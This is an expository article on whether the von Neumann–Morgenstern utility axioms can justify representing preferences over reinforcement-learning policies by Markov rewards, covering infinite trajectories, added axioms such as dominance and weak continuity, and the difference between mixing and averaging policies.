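# Whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can characterise preferences over policies in reinforcement learning

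## What the theorem says and what reinforcement learning asks of it

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility theorem, proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947, is a result in decision theory about choice under risk. A person's preferences between gambles obey the theorem's four axioms if and only if the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some numerical function, called the utility. In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from a stream of numbers called rewards. RL also ranks ways of acting by an expected value, that of the total reward they bring.

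The likeness suggests that if someone's preferences about how an agent should behave are rational, some reward function must capture them. Whether that follows depends on details that the likeness obscures, beginning with what the outcomes of the gambles are.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

Let O be a finite set of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over O, and Δ(O) is the set of all lotteries. An outcome that is certain also counts as a lottery. For lotteries A and B and a number p between 0 and 1, the mixture pA + (1−p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B with probability 1−p. Probabilities in nested mixtures multiply, so an even chance between ½A + ½B and C is the same lottery as ¼A + ¼B + ½C. The theory therefore cannot represent a preference for the extra stage of chance. We write A ≽ B when A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B when A is strictly better,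 and A ~ B when the two are equally good.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states the axioms in the form below and explains them using an apple, a banana and chocolate as examples.

Completeness requires that, for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana satisfies this, because indifference is a judgement that each is at least as good as the other, but someone who finds the two impossible to compare does not.

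Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A person who strictly prefers apple to banana, banana to chocolate and chocolate to apple violates this. Preferences that are complete and transitive rank the options, with ties allowed. Neither axiom involves probabilities.

Independence requires that for all A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Suppose two coins have the same bias and both give chocolate on tails, but one gives an apple on heads and the other a banana. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas must then prefer the apple coin, whatever the bias. The right-to-left half of the axiom rules out someone who ranks getting a banana for certain below everything else, but is indifferent between all lotteries with any chance of an apple, be it 1% or 100%. This person satisfies the other axioms and the left-to-right half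 of independence, yet no utility function represents their preferences by expected utility, because the indifference would force the apple and the banana to have equal utility.

Under the continuity axiom, if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p in [0, 1]. For example, an ordinary eater who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate is indifferent, for some p, between a certain banana and a gamble that gives an apple with probability p and chocolate otherwise. Someone with a dangerous chocolate allergy may have no such p, because they prefer a certain apple to the banana but prefer the banana to any gamble that could give them chocolate.

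The theorem then runs as follows. A preference relation on Δ(O) obeys all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries A and B,

A ≽ B exactly when Σ A(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ B(o)·u(o),

where the sums run over the outcomes o. The function is unique up to positive affine change, meaning that v represents the same preferences just when v = a·u + b for some a > 0. Set the utility of the apple at 1 and of the chocolate at 0. If the break-even weight for the banana is 0.6, its utility is 0.6, and the proof builds the whole function out of such break-even weights. The zero and the unit are free, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but ratios of differences are not: on every admissible scale the step from chocolate to banana is one and a half times the step from banana to apple.

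The theorem requires a preference between every two lotteries over O, including lotteries that nobody will ever offer. It does not restrict the shape of u. Any assignment of numbers to outcomes is the utility function of some preference relation that obeys the axioms, so two dollars need not have twice the utility of one.

### Environments, policies and rewards

In RL, an environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability τ(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a distribution over starting states. It does not yet include a reward. For example, a cleaning robot might work in two rooms, a kitchen and a hall. It starts in the kitchen, and at each step it either sweeps or mops and then moves to the other room. This environment has two states and two actions, and nothing in it is random.

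A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. The robot has four deterministic stationary policies, named by kitchen job and then hall job: mop–sweep, mop–mop, sweep–sweep and sweep–mop. A stationary policy can also be random, such as tossing a fair coin in each room to choose the job. A history-dependent policy can use the whole past, as in "do the job that this room did not get last time". In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) consider only stationary policies because common learning algorithms such as Q-learning consider no others, whereas Bowling and colleagues allow history-dependent policies.

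A trajectory ξ is a complete sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), infinite unless the episode has a fixed length. A policy in an environment produces a probability distribution over trajectories, called its trajectory lottery. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses "lottery" in the same sense. The robot's four named policies each produce one trajectory with certainty, while the coin-tossing policy spreads its probability over uncountably many.

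Reward comes last. A Markov reward R attaches a number R(s, a, s′) to each single transition, whatever happened before it. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum

G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …,

with a discount factor γ below 1, and the value of a policy is its expected return, J(π) = E[G(ξ)], with the expectation taken over the policy's trajectory lottery.

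Suppose the robot earns 3 for mopping the kitchen, 3 for sweeping the hall and nothing otherwise, with γ = ½. Mop–sweep earns 3 at every step, so its return is 3 + 3/2 + 3/4 + … = 6. Mop–mop earns only in the kitchen, at every other step, so its return is 3 + 3/4 + 3/16 + … = 4. Sweep–sweep earns only in the hall and gets 2, and sweep–mop gets 0. These returns give a policy ordering, which is a complete and transitive ranking of the available policies with ties allowed. Every Markov reward gives a policy ordering when combined with a discount factor.

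### The inference and the quarrel over it

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

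The VNM theorem does not by itself prove that every rational goal has a reward function. If rational preferences obey the axioms, they maximise the expected utility of outcomes. RL also maximises an expectation, but of the sum of rewards collected along the way, and the theorem does not establish that utility can be written as such a sum.

In 2025, Joar Skalse recalled that someone at a conference three years earlier had claimed there was a mathematical proof that reward functions can express all reasonable preferences. He guessed that the person had the VNM theorem in mind, and said that it does not apply in the RL setting. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives three reasons. Decision theorists commonly assume finitely many outcomes, while an environment can have infinitely many trajectories. They assume preferences over every distribution on those outcomes,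 while RL usually considers only the distributions that some policy can produce. They also allow any function from outcomes to numbers as a utility, but many functions on trajectories are not the return of any reward. The paper concludes, more mildly than Skalse's remark, that results from decision theory carry over to RL only sometimes.

Other researchers build on the theorem without reservation. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) presents it for distributions over a finite set of trajectories, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses it as the starting point for an axiomatic account of sequential decisions. Bowling and colleagues take the outcomes to be histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Before specifying any environment, they assume a preference relation over all distributions that give positive probability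 to only finitely many histories. They then use this relation to rank policies. One policy is at least as good as another if there is some length N such that, for every n ≥ N, the distribution it produces over histories of length n is at least as good as the other's.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The theorem holds for Bowling and colleagues' relation because they supply the preferences over all the mixtures that it requires. Skalse's objection holds when someone starts with only a ranking of the policies in one environment. The claim that the theorem "does not apply" is too strong if read literally, but it seems right as an answer to the person at the conference, because even where the theorem applies, it yields a utility for whole histories and not a Markov reward.

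The theorem's utility u over histories can be turned into a reward. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for making transition t after history h as the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards add up along a history to its final utility minus the utility of the empty history. So if rewards may depend on the entire past, the four axioms are enough for Bowling and colleagues' reading of the reward hypothesis, but computing the reward requires a complete memory of what has happened. They have to add a further axiom to get a reward that depends only on the latest transition.

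### Reproducing a ranking, not only its top

The question can now take a precise form. Given an environment and an ordering ≽ of its policies, when do a Markov reward R and a discount factor γ exist such that, for every pair of policies,

π₁ ≽ π₂ exactly when J(π₁) ≥ J(π₂)?

The exact setup varies between papers. Subramani and colleagues let the designer choose γ along with R, and their orderings cover randomised stationary policies. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat γ as part of the environment, rank only deterministic policies and allow partial rankings.

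A much easier question is whether some reward makes one desired policy optimal. For a stationary policy without randomness, a reward of 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other action is enough, and Skalse and Abate call this version of the problem rather trivial. Suppose the robot's owner wants sweep–mop. With γ = ½, this reward gives sweep–mop a value of 0, sweep–sweep −2/3, mop–mop −4/3 and mop–sweep −2. Sweep–mop ranks first, as the owner wants, but the order of the other three comes from the choice of reward and discount factor, not from the owner's preferences. An owner who thought mop–sweep second best would still find it ranked last.

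Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because whenever all three moves are optimal, always playing rock is optimal too. Unreachable states cause a smaller problem. Abel and colleagues describe a two-state environment in which the agent never enters one of the states. Two policies that differ only in that state have the same expected return from the start, so neither can be the only optimal policy.

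Skalse and Abate argue on practical grounds that the reward should capture the whole ranking of policies. In a complex environment, such as a robotics problem, training seldom finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to rank correctly the imperfect policies that training may produce. Abel and colleagues make the point with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire square. If the task is just to reach the goal as fast as possible, it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stays at the start forever, though most designers would care about the difference.

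Some rankings are out of reach. Let the robot's owner want a different job done in each room, without caring which room gets which, so that mop–sweep and sweep–mop both rank above mop–mop and sweep–sweep. For any reward and any γ, the value of a policy is

J = (reward for its kitchen job + γ · reward for its hall job) / (1 − γ²).

It follows that

J(mop–sweep) + J(sweep–mop) = J(mop–mop) + J(sweep–sweep),

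because each side contains each of the four possible rewards exactly once. If both policies on the left had a higher value than both on the right, the two sums could not be equal. Abel and colleagues give the same pattern with abstract states and actions, as one instance of a general theorem: whether a task is a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies or a partial ordering of trajectories, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward exists.

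The equation also shows that whether a suitable reward exists depends on exactly what is required of it. Suppose every policy except sweep–mop is acceptable. No reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good and sweep–mop worse, because if three of the policies have equal value, the equation gives the fourth the same value. But a reward can place all three above sweep–mop, as the one that produced the values 6, 4, 2 and 0 does.

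### What counts as an outcome

The owner's preferences do not look irrational. They are complete and transitive, and they also satisfy independence and continuity if the outcomes are suitably chosen. The VNM theorem does not specify what the outcomes are, so whoever applies it must choose them. In RL there are at least three candidates: the policy, the trajectory and the single transition.

Suppose the outcomes are policies. A lottery is then a random draw that decides which policy the robot will run. The owner needs preferences over these draws, which a ranking of policies alone doesn't provide. If those preferences obey the axioms, the theorem assigns a number to each policy. Scores of 1 for mop–sweep and sweep–mop and 0 for the other two represent the owner's wish. But these scores have no connection with anything that happens at a given step, so deriving them shows nothing about reward.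 For four policies, a ranking alone would have been enough to write down scores in the right order. Subramani and colleagues catalogue 17 ways to specify an objective and list this one as "functions from policies to reals", where J is arbitrary.

The theorem constrains policy scores more when the outcomes are trajectories, at least when there are finitely many of them. It gives a trajectory utility u(ξ), and a policy's score is the expectation of u over its trajectory lottery. Two policies that produce the same trajectory lottery must therefore tie. Bowling and colleagues set aside the example of the unreachable state for this reason, since its two policies lead to identical distributions over what happens and a preference between them is not a preference about outcomes. The scores of randomised policies also follow from those of trajectories. A trajectory utility can still represent the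 owner's wish if it assigns 1 to the trajectory in which the kitchen always gets the mop and the hall the broom, 1 to the one with the jobs swapped, and 0 to everything else. The policy of tossing a fair coin in each room then scores 0, because the chance that its tosses match either pattern forever is zero. The theorem gives no reason why u should be a discounted sum of rewards, and in this example it is not.

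A Markov reward assigns a number to each transition. The value of a policy is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the expected discounted number of times the policy makes that transition, so it does not depend on which transitions occur together in one run. The owner's wish, however, is entirely about which jobs occur together. An even toss between mop–sweep and sweep–mop produces each transition as often, in expectation, as an even toss between mop–mop and sweep–sweep. Every Markov reward therefore gives the two tosses the same value, even though the first always gives the owner what they wanted and the second never does.

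## Where the proof needs finitely many outcomes, and what infinite trajectories change

Skalse and Abate's first reason for caution was that an environment can have infinitely many trajectories. The theorem still holds for an infinite set of outcomes as long as each lottery involves only finitely many of them. But a policy that keeps acting at random forever produces a lottery over infinitely many trajectories, and the four axioms don't guarantee a trajectory utility for such lotteries.

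### The proof for finitely many outcomes

Let O be finite and let ≽ obey the four axioms. Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes, and because there are only finitely many, the ranking has a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. If b ~ w, all lotteries are equally good and a constant u represents the preferences. Otherwise b ≻ w, and we write L(p) for the mixture pb + (1−p)w.

L(p) gets better as p, the probability of b, rises. Independence, applied to b ≻ w, gives L(p) ≻ w for every p above 0. If q < p, then L(q) is the same as running L(p) with probability q/p and getting w otherwise. Replacing that w with another run of L(p) turns the whole lottery into L(p). By independence, this replacement is an improvement, so L(p) ≻ L(q).

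The next step, calibration, uses continuity to find a weight u(o) for each outcome o such that o ~ L(u(o)). This weight is unique because L(p) gets strictly better as p rises. In particular, u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.

Substitution then extends u from outcomes to lotteries. Let A give the outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities a₁, …, aₙ. We can write A as a₁o₁ + (1−a₁)A′, where A′ is the lottery that remains if o₁ does not occur. By independence, replacing o₁ with L(u(o₁)) leaves the lottery equally good. We can replace each of the other outcomes in the same way. After n replacements only b and w are left, and b has probability Σ aᵢu(oᵢ). So A is exactly as good as L(p), where p is A's expected utility. Since a higher p is better, lotteries rank in order of their expected utilities.

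In the earlier example, the utilities were 1 for an apple, 0.6 for a banana and 0 for chocolate. Suppose a lottery gives a 30% chance of an apple, 50% of a banana and 20% of chocolate. Replacing the banana with its break-even gamble raises the chance of an apple to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the lottery is exactly as good as a certain banana.

The proof uses finiteness twice, first to guarantee a best and a worst outcome, and then to guarantee that the list of substitutions ends. Calibration takes one outcome at a time, so it works for any number of outcomes.

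Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, sorts the assumptions of utility theories into order, independence and Archimedean assumptions, and writes that Archimedean assumptions ensure that numerical utilities exist when the set of alternatives is infinite. Continuity plays that role in the VNM theorem. It is needed even with three outcomes, because there are infinitely many lotteries over them. But continuity only concerns mixtures of lotteries taken three at a time, and infinite trajectories need a further condition on what happens at the limit of an infinite sequence of lotteries.

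### Infinitely many outcomes, finitely many at a time

The rest of the argument uses a simpler environment than the cleaning robot's. It has one state and two actions, pressing a button and waiting. The agent takes one action at every step, so a trajectory is an infinite sequence of presses and waits.

Someone might want the agent to press at least once, but as late as possible. They could assign utility 1 − 1/n to a trajectory whose first press is at step n, and −1 to a trajectory with no press. Delaying the first press by one step always increases the utility, so no trajectory is best and the first step of the proof fails.

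We can easily repair the proof by choosing any two outcomes b and w with b ≻ w as reference points and calibrating everything between them as before. If an outcome o is better than b, we find the q for which b ~ qo + (1−q)w and set u(o) = 1/q. For example, if a 25% chance of o, with w otherwise, is as good as b, then u(o) = 4. If o is worse than w, we find the q for which w ~ qb + (1−q)o and set u(o) = −q/(1−q). The resulting u may be unbounded.

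The substitutions still end if every lottery has finite support, meaning that it assigns all its probability to finitely many outcomes. Different lotteries may use different outcomes. So the theorem holds for any set of outcomes, finite or infinite, provided that the preferences are over finite-support lotteries.

Bowling and colleagues use this form. With finitely many observations and actions, there are only finitely many histories of each length, so a policy's distribution over histories of length n has finite support.

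Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved a more general theorem in 1953. They begin with a mixture space, which is any set with an operation that combines two elements x and y and a weight p into a further element px + (1−p)y. The operation has to follow three rules:

- 1x + 0y = x.
- px + (1−p)y = (1−p)y + px.
- q(px + (1−p)y) + (1−q)y = qpx + (1−qp)y.

Take a complete and transitive preference relation on such a set that obeys independence and a form of continuity. (For any x, y and z, the weights at which px + (1−p)y is at least as good as z must form a closed set, and so must the weights at which it is at most as good.) Herstein and Milnor showed that some function U represents the preferences and satisfies

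U(px + (1−p)y) = pU(x) + (1−p)U(y).

For lotteries with finite support, this recovers the earlier result. Let u(o) be the value of U when o is certain. Applying the equation once for each outcome in the lottery then shows that U is the expectation of u.

The set of all probability distributions over infinite trajectories is also a mixture space, so the theorem provides a U there too. But a trajectory utility need not follow, because the equation relies on splitting off outcomes that have positive probability. If no trajectory has positive probability, this step is impossible, and the value of U for the lottery may have no connection with its values for single trajectories.

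### A policy that never stops tossing coins

If an episode in the button environment lasts T steps, there are 2^T trajectories, and the finite theorem applies to lotteries over them. If the episode never ends, each trajectory is an infinite binary sequence, with 1 for a press and 0 for a wait, and there are uncountably many such sequences. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step matches the first n steps of any given trajectory with probability 1/2ⁿ. This probability approaches zero as n grows, so the policy gives each trajectory probability zero.

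The randomness can also come from the environment. If its transitions never stop being random, even a deterministic policy can spread its probability in the same way, and there may be no policy whose trajectory lottery has finite support.

Defining such lotteries takes some care, because some sets of infinite trajectories are too irregular to have a probability. Subramani and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a trajectory lottery as an infinite sequence of ordinary distributions, one over the initial segments of each length. By a standard result in probability theory, if these distributions are consistent with one another, they determine a unique distribution over infinite trajectories.

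The axioms do not guarantee that the utility from the finite-support theorem also ranks the coin-tossing lotteries correctly, as a counterexample shows.

If the agent in the button environment can use history-dependent policies, every distribution over trajectories is the trajectory lottery of some policy. After each history, that policy presses the button with the conditional probability that the distribution gives to a press at that point. Any mixture of available lotteries is therefore also available, and the four axioms can be stated for these lotteries without imagining options the agent doesn't have.

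For a lottery A, add up the probabilities of all the single trajectories that have positive probability, and let D(A) be the share of probability left over:

D(A) = 1 − Σ A({ξ}).

"Always press" has D = 0, since one trajectory has probability 1. The fair-coin policy has D = 1. A policy that tosses one coin to decide whether to wait forever or keep tossing has D = ½. We can rank lotteries by D, preferring higher values.

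The probability of a single trajectory in a mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities in the two parts, so

D(pA + (1−p)B) = pD(A) + (1−p)D(B).

All four axioms follow. Completeness and transitivity hold because the values of D are numbers. Independence holds because mixing both A and B with C multiplies D(A) and D(B) by p and adds the same amount, (1−p)D(C), to each, so their difference is multiplied by p. For continuity, suppose D(A) ≥ D(B) ≥ D(C). If D(A) and D(C) differ, the break-even weight on A is (D(B) − D(C)) / (D(A) − D(C)). If they are equal, any weight works.

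No trajectory utility u represents this ranking. Every trajectory that is certain has D = 0, so all trajectories tie and u would have to be constant. Every lottery would then have the same expected utility, but the ranking puts the fair-coin policy strictly above "always press".

This is consistent with Herstein and Milnor's theorem, because D is itself a function U of the kind the theorem guarantees. But this U cannot be written as the expectation of a function of single trajectories. The finite-support theorem also holds, since D is 0 for every finite-support lottery, so all such lotteries are equally preferred and a constant u correctly represents the preferences among them.

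It is hard to imagine anyone having these preferences. A security firm might want a guard's rounds to be unpredictable, but a guard who chose routes by coin toss for a thousand years and then settled into a fixed one would still have D = 0. The example matters for a logical reason: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity all hold over every lottery the agent can produce, yet there is no trajectory utility.

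The counterexample needs history-dependent policies. A stationary policy in the button environment presses with a fixed probability, so D = 0 if that probability is 0 or 1, and D = 1 otherwise. A trajectory utility that assigns 0 to "always press" and "always wait" and 1 to every other trajectory reproduces the ranking of these policies. This utility fails once policies can depend on history, because "press once, then wait forever" would score 1 even though it has D = 0.

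### Extra axioms that restore a trajectory utility

Decision theorists dealt with this problem long before anyone raised it for RL. In 1954, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick strengthened independence to cover infinitely many substitutions at once. Let A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, … be two sequences of lotteries with Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i. Their axiom requires the mixture of the A's with weights p₁, p₂, … to be at least as good as the mixture of the B's with the same weights, and strictly better if some Aᵢ with a positive weight is strictly better than Bᵢ. The result is an expected-utility representation for every lottery that puts all its probability on countably many outcomes.

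Continuity also forces u to be bounded. Suppose that a first press at step n had utility n. A history-dependent policy can make its first press at step 2 with probability ½, at step 4 with probability ¼, at step 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Continuity requires some mixture of this policy and "first press at step 1" to be exactly as good as "first press at step 2". But any positive chance of the policy makes the mixture infinitely good, and a zero chance leaves it worth 1, not 2, so no such mixture exists.

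Allowing countable mixtures does not rule out the counterexample, however. The equation for D also holds for mixtures of countably many lotteries, so the ranking by D satisfies Blackwell and Girshick's axiom. The counterexample remains because the fair-coin lottery is not a countable mixture of single trajectories.

Dominance axioms, which Fishburn developed in later work, do exclude the ranking by D. In one form, dominance requires that if A is certain to produce a trajectory from some set, and every trajectory in that set is at least as good as B, then A ≽ B. Likewise, if every trajectory in the set is at most as good as B, then B ≽ A. Under the ranking by D, each individual trajectory ties with "always wait". Dominance therefore requires the fair-coin policy to tie with "always wait" too, but it does not.

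Dominance lets us show that Herstein and Milnor's U is the expectation of a utility on single trajectories. Let u(ξ) be the value of U when ξ is certain. By much the same reasoning as before, u is bounded, so we can cut its range into finitely many slices of width ε. Splitting a lottery A by the slice that the trajectory's utility falls in makes it a mixture of finitely many lotteries, one for each slice. By dominance, the value of U for each of these lotteries lies in its slice, so U(A) differs from the expectation of u by at most ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, U(A) equals that expectation.

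The argument requires u to be measurable, so that every slice has a probability, and Fishburn's assumptions guarantee this. The axioms yield a bounded, measurable trajectory utility, which need not be continuous or have any other regularity.

In 1972, Jean-Michel Grandmont instead used an axiom about limits, called weak continuity. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, lotteries A₁, A₂, … converge weakly to A if, for every finite history, the probability under Aₙ that the trajectory begins with that history approaches its probability under A. Weak continuity requires that if the lotteries converge weakly to A and every Aₙ is at least as good as B, then A is also at least as good as B. The same must hold with "at most as good as".

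Together with the other axioms, this gives a bounded, continuous utility function on trajectories. Continuity here means that for any ε > 0 there is an n such that any two trajectories that agree for their first n steps differ in utility by less than ε.

The reason is that finite-support lotteries can approximate all the others. An agent that tosses a fair coin for n steps and then waits forever can produce at most 2ⁿ trajectories, so the earlier theorem gives the expected utility of the resulting lottery. As n grows, these lotteries converge weakly to the one that the fair-coin policy produces, and weak continuity extends the representation to that limit. The ranking by D violates weak continuity here, because D is 0 for every n and 1 in the limit.

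Every ranking by discounted Markov reward is weakly continuous. If two trajectories agree for n steps, their returns differ by at most γⁿ/(1−γ) times the gap between the largest and smallest rewards. With γ = ½ and rewards between 0 and 1, trajectories that agree for ten steps have returns within 0.002 of each other. So anyone who expresses their preferences over trajectory lotteries with a discounted Markov reward has to accept weak continuity, whether or not they think rationality requires it.

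### Objectives that depend on the distant future

Weak continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a trajectory utility. Two objectives that RL researchers use in practice violate it but still have a trajectory utility.

Limit-average reward ranks policies by their reward per step in the long run:

J(π) = lim (1/N) · E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_{N−1}] as N → ∞,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. Let a press earn 1 and a wait earn 0. The policy "wait for n steps, then press forever" has a long-run average of 1, however large n is. But as n grows its trajectory lottery converges weakly to that of "always wait", which has an average of 0.

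The trajectory utility is the long-run average reward along the trajectory. Since rewards are bounded, its expectation equals J(π) whenever the average converges with probability 1, as it does for any stationary policy in a finite environment. A history-dependent policy can prevent convergence. If it presses once, waits ten times, presses a hundred times, waits a thousand times and so on, the average oscillates forever and J is undefined. Limit-average reward then doesn't give a complete ranking without an added convention, such as using the limit inferior of the average.

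Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing infinite sequences. Its formulas combine statements about single transitions using logical connectives such as "not" and "or" and the temporal operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". For instance, "press the button only finitely often" becomes "eventually, always not press". As an RL objective, an LTL formula ranks policies by the probability that the trajectory makes it true. This probability is the expected value of a trajectory utility that is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

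This utility is not continuous. The policy "press for n steps, then wait forever" satisfies the formula for every n, but the weak limit of these policies, "always press", does not. Watching the agent for a finite time cannot reveal whether it will press only finitely often, because every finite history can continue either way.

The jump also appears among stationary policies. If the agent presses with probability ε at each step, then for any ε > 0 it presses infinitely often with probability 1, and the policy scores 0. At ε = 0, the policy scores 1. No Markov reward can reproduce this ranking, because the value J is continuous in ε. If J is the same for all positive ε, it must also be the same at ε = 0, so the policy that never presses cannot rank strictly higher than the others.

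Subramani and colleagues prove in general that LTL and limit-average reward can each express policy orderings that Markov rewards cannot, and they trace this to the same discontinuity. Neither formalism is simply more powerful, because discounted Markov rewards can also express orderings that each of them cannot. An LTL formula is either true or false, so in a deterministic environment it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies. Limit-average reward ignores any finite beginning, so it cannot rank an agent that presses once at the start above one that never presses.

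Both objectives are expectations of a bounded function on trajectories, so they satisfy the dominance axiom whenever they are defined. Someone who wants the axioms to allow both objectives should therefore add dominance to the original four rather than weak continuity.

### How reinforcement learning papers handle the infinite horizon

Most work that brings the VNM theorem into RL applies it only to lotteries with finite support instead of adopting these axioms. It then adds a rule for infinite behaviour.

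Bowling and colleagues require the better policy to be at least as good as the other at every history length from some point on. They apply the same test to rewards. Let Vₙ be the expected sum of a policy's first n rewards, including any discounting. One policy is at least as good as another if its Vₙ is at least as large for all sufficiently large n.

The rule covers cases where the infinite sum does not exist. Without discounting, for example, a policy that earns 2 per step and one that earns 1 per step both have an infinite total, but the first policy's partial sums are larger from the start. Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher average reward always has larger partial sums eventually. If two policies have the same average, they compare each policy's bias, which is the limit of its total reward in excess of the average. The policy with the higher bias eventually has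 larger partial sums.

But the rule can leave two policies unranked. Imagine a club that an agent may enter or stay out of. Outside, it earns 0 at every step. On entering it receives 1, and from then on it alternately pays 2 and receives 2, unless it leaves, after which it earns 0 forever. With no discounting, the partial sums for entering and staying in are

1, −1, 1, −1, …

while those for staying out are 0, 0, 0, 0, …. Neither policy is ahead from some point on, so neither is at least as good as the other. The results about averages do not help, since both averages are 0 and the oscillating sums give the policy of staying in no bias.

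The preferences over histories here come from a Markov reward, so they satisfy the four VNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference, the axiom the paper adds to obtain such a reward. They are complete over lotteries on finite histories, but the rule does not extend that completeness to policies, so the resulting relation may not be a policy ordering.

With discounting, the rule agrees with the usual measure J whenever two policies have different discounted values, but it can still disagree when they tie. Let γ = ½ and raise the alternating payments from 2 to 3. The partial sums for staying in are now 1, −½, ¼, −⅛ and so on, with limit 0. Staying in and staying out therefore tie at 0 under J, but the rule still leaves them unranked. The rule can also rank one policy above another when J ties them. An agent that pays 1 at the first step and earns 1 at every later step has return −1 + ½ + ¼ + … =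 0, but each partial sum is negative, so the rule places it strictly below an agent that always earns 0. These disagreements seem minor unless one needs the ordering to be exact.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, avoids infinite support by treating "prospects" as the outcomes. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy, possibly history-dependent, and represents the whole random process that follows. Preferences are defined over finite-support lotteries on prospects, and the VNM theorem then assigns a utility U to each prospect. The fair-coin policy causes no difficulty because the whole process it generates counts as one outcome.

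There is also a principled reason for this choice. In a trajectory, the uncertainty has already been resolved. Suppose an agent risks ending up in a difficult part of the environment but happens to avoid it. Pitis argues that to judge the resulting trajectory, one must either ignore the risk or make assumptions about how the agent would have behaved there. Judging a prospect takes the risk into account because the outcome is still uncertain.

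The drawback is that an agent can only choose between prospects that begin in its current state, so nobody ever faces a choice between most of these prospects. Pitis imagines the designer choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which situation the agent will be in, and admits that preferences over prospects are difficult to express in practice.

Treating the whole process as one outcome also means that the theorem alone cannot relate the utility of the process to what happens along the way. A further axiom, horizon continuity, provides part of this link. Let ΠₙΩ be the policy that follows Π for n steps and Ω afterwards. The axiom requires the utility of ΠₙΩ to approach that of Π as n grows, whatever Ω is, so what the agent does in the very distant future must matter less and less.

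Horizon continuity excludes many preferences that Bowling and colleagues' rule allows. Under limit-average reward in the button environment, ΠₙΩ has the same average as Ω for every n, so its utility cannot approach that of Π unless Π and Ω tie. The preference for pressing only finitely often violates the condition when Π always presses and Ω always waits, and the ranking by D violates it when Π tosses coins and Ω waits. In the club without discounting, staying in for n steps and then leaving is worth 1 if n is odd and −1 if n is even, so the utilities have no limit as n grows. The eventual rule leaves two policies in the club unranked, whereas horizon continuity excludes the undiscounted preferences altogether.

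Unlike Grandmont's axiom, horizon continuity does not require utility to be bounded on every trajectory. Pitis allows particular trajectories of probability zero to have unbounded reward, as long as the random process that might produce them has a well-defined utility. Earlier economists assumed bounded utilities over arbitrary sequences, and Pitis objects that many of these sequences cannot occur. For example, a chess program does not need to evaluate a game in which the same opening move repeats forever.

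An older axiom, countable transitivity, does similar work for preferences that come without numbers. It goes back to Sobel (1975), in *Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, which extends to infinite horizons a theory of sequential decisions that starts from an order of preference over outcomes instead of numerical rewards. (Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis with countable transitivity, but Pitis credits Sobel with it and states horizon continuity as a comparable axiom in terms of utility.)

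Ordinary transitivity links any finite number of comparisons, but an infinite horizon can require infinitely many. One example is Pitis's proof that if any policy is optimal, some stationary policy is optimal. The proof starts from an optimal policy Π and defines π as the stationary policy that applies Π's first-step rule at every step. Following π for n steps and then Π is at least as good as following Π from the start, for any finite n. No finite chain of these comparisons covers the policy that follows π forever, so the proof uses horizon continuity to conclude that this policy is also at least as good as Π.

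## Why the axioms cannot be stated directly over policies

Even if every episode has a fixed length, which removes the difficulties with infinite trajectories, we cannot apply the axioms directly to a ranking of policies. Independence and continuity are conditions on mixtures, so we can state them for a set of policies only if the set contains the mixture of any two of its members. The set of stationary policies usually does not.

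### Mixing two policies and averaging them

Take an environment with one state and two actions, a and b, and let each episode last two steps. There are four trajectories: aa, ab, ba and bb. We can combine the policies "always a" and "always b" in two ways. One is to toss a fair coin before the episode and follow whichever policy it selects, which is a mixture in the theorem's sense. The other is to average the action probabilities, which gives the stationary policy that chooses a with probability ½ at each step. The resulting trajectory lotteries are different:

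| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss before the episode | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Averaged action probabilities | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

No stationary policy reproduces the first row. If a policy chooses a with probability p at both steps, it produces aa with probability p² and bb with probability (1−p)². For both to equal ½, p and 1−p would each have to be about 0.71, but they must sum to 1.

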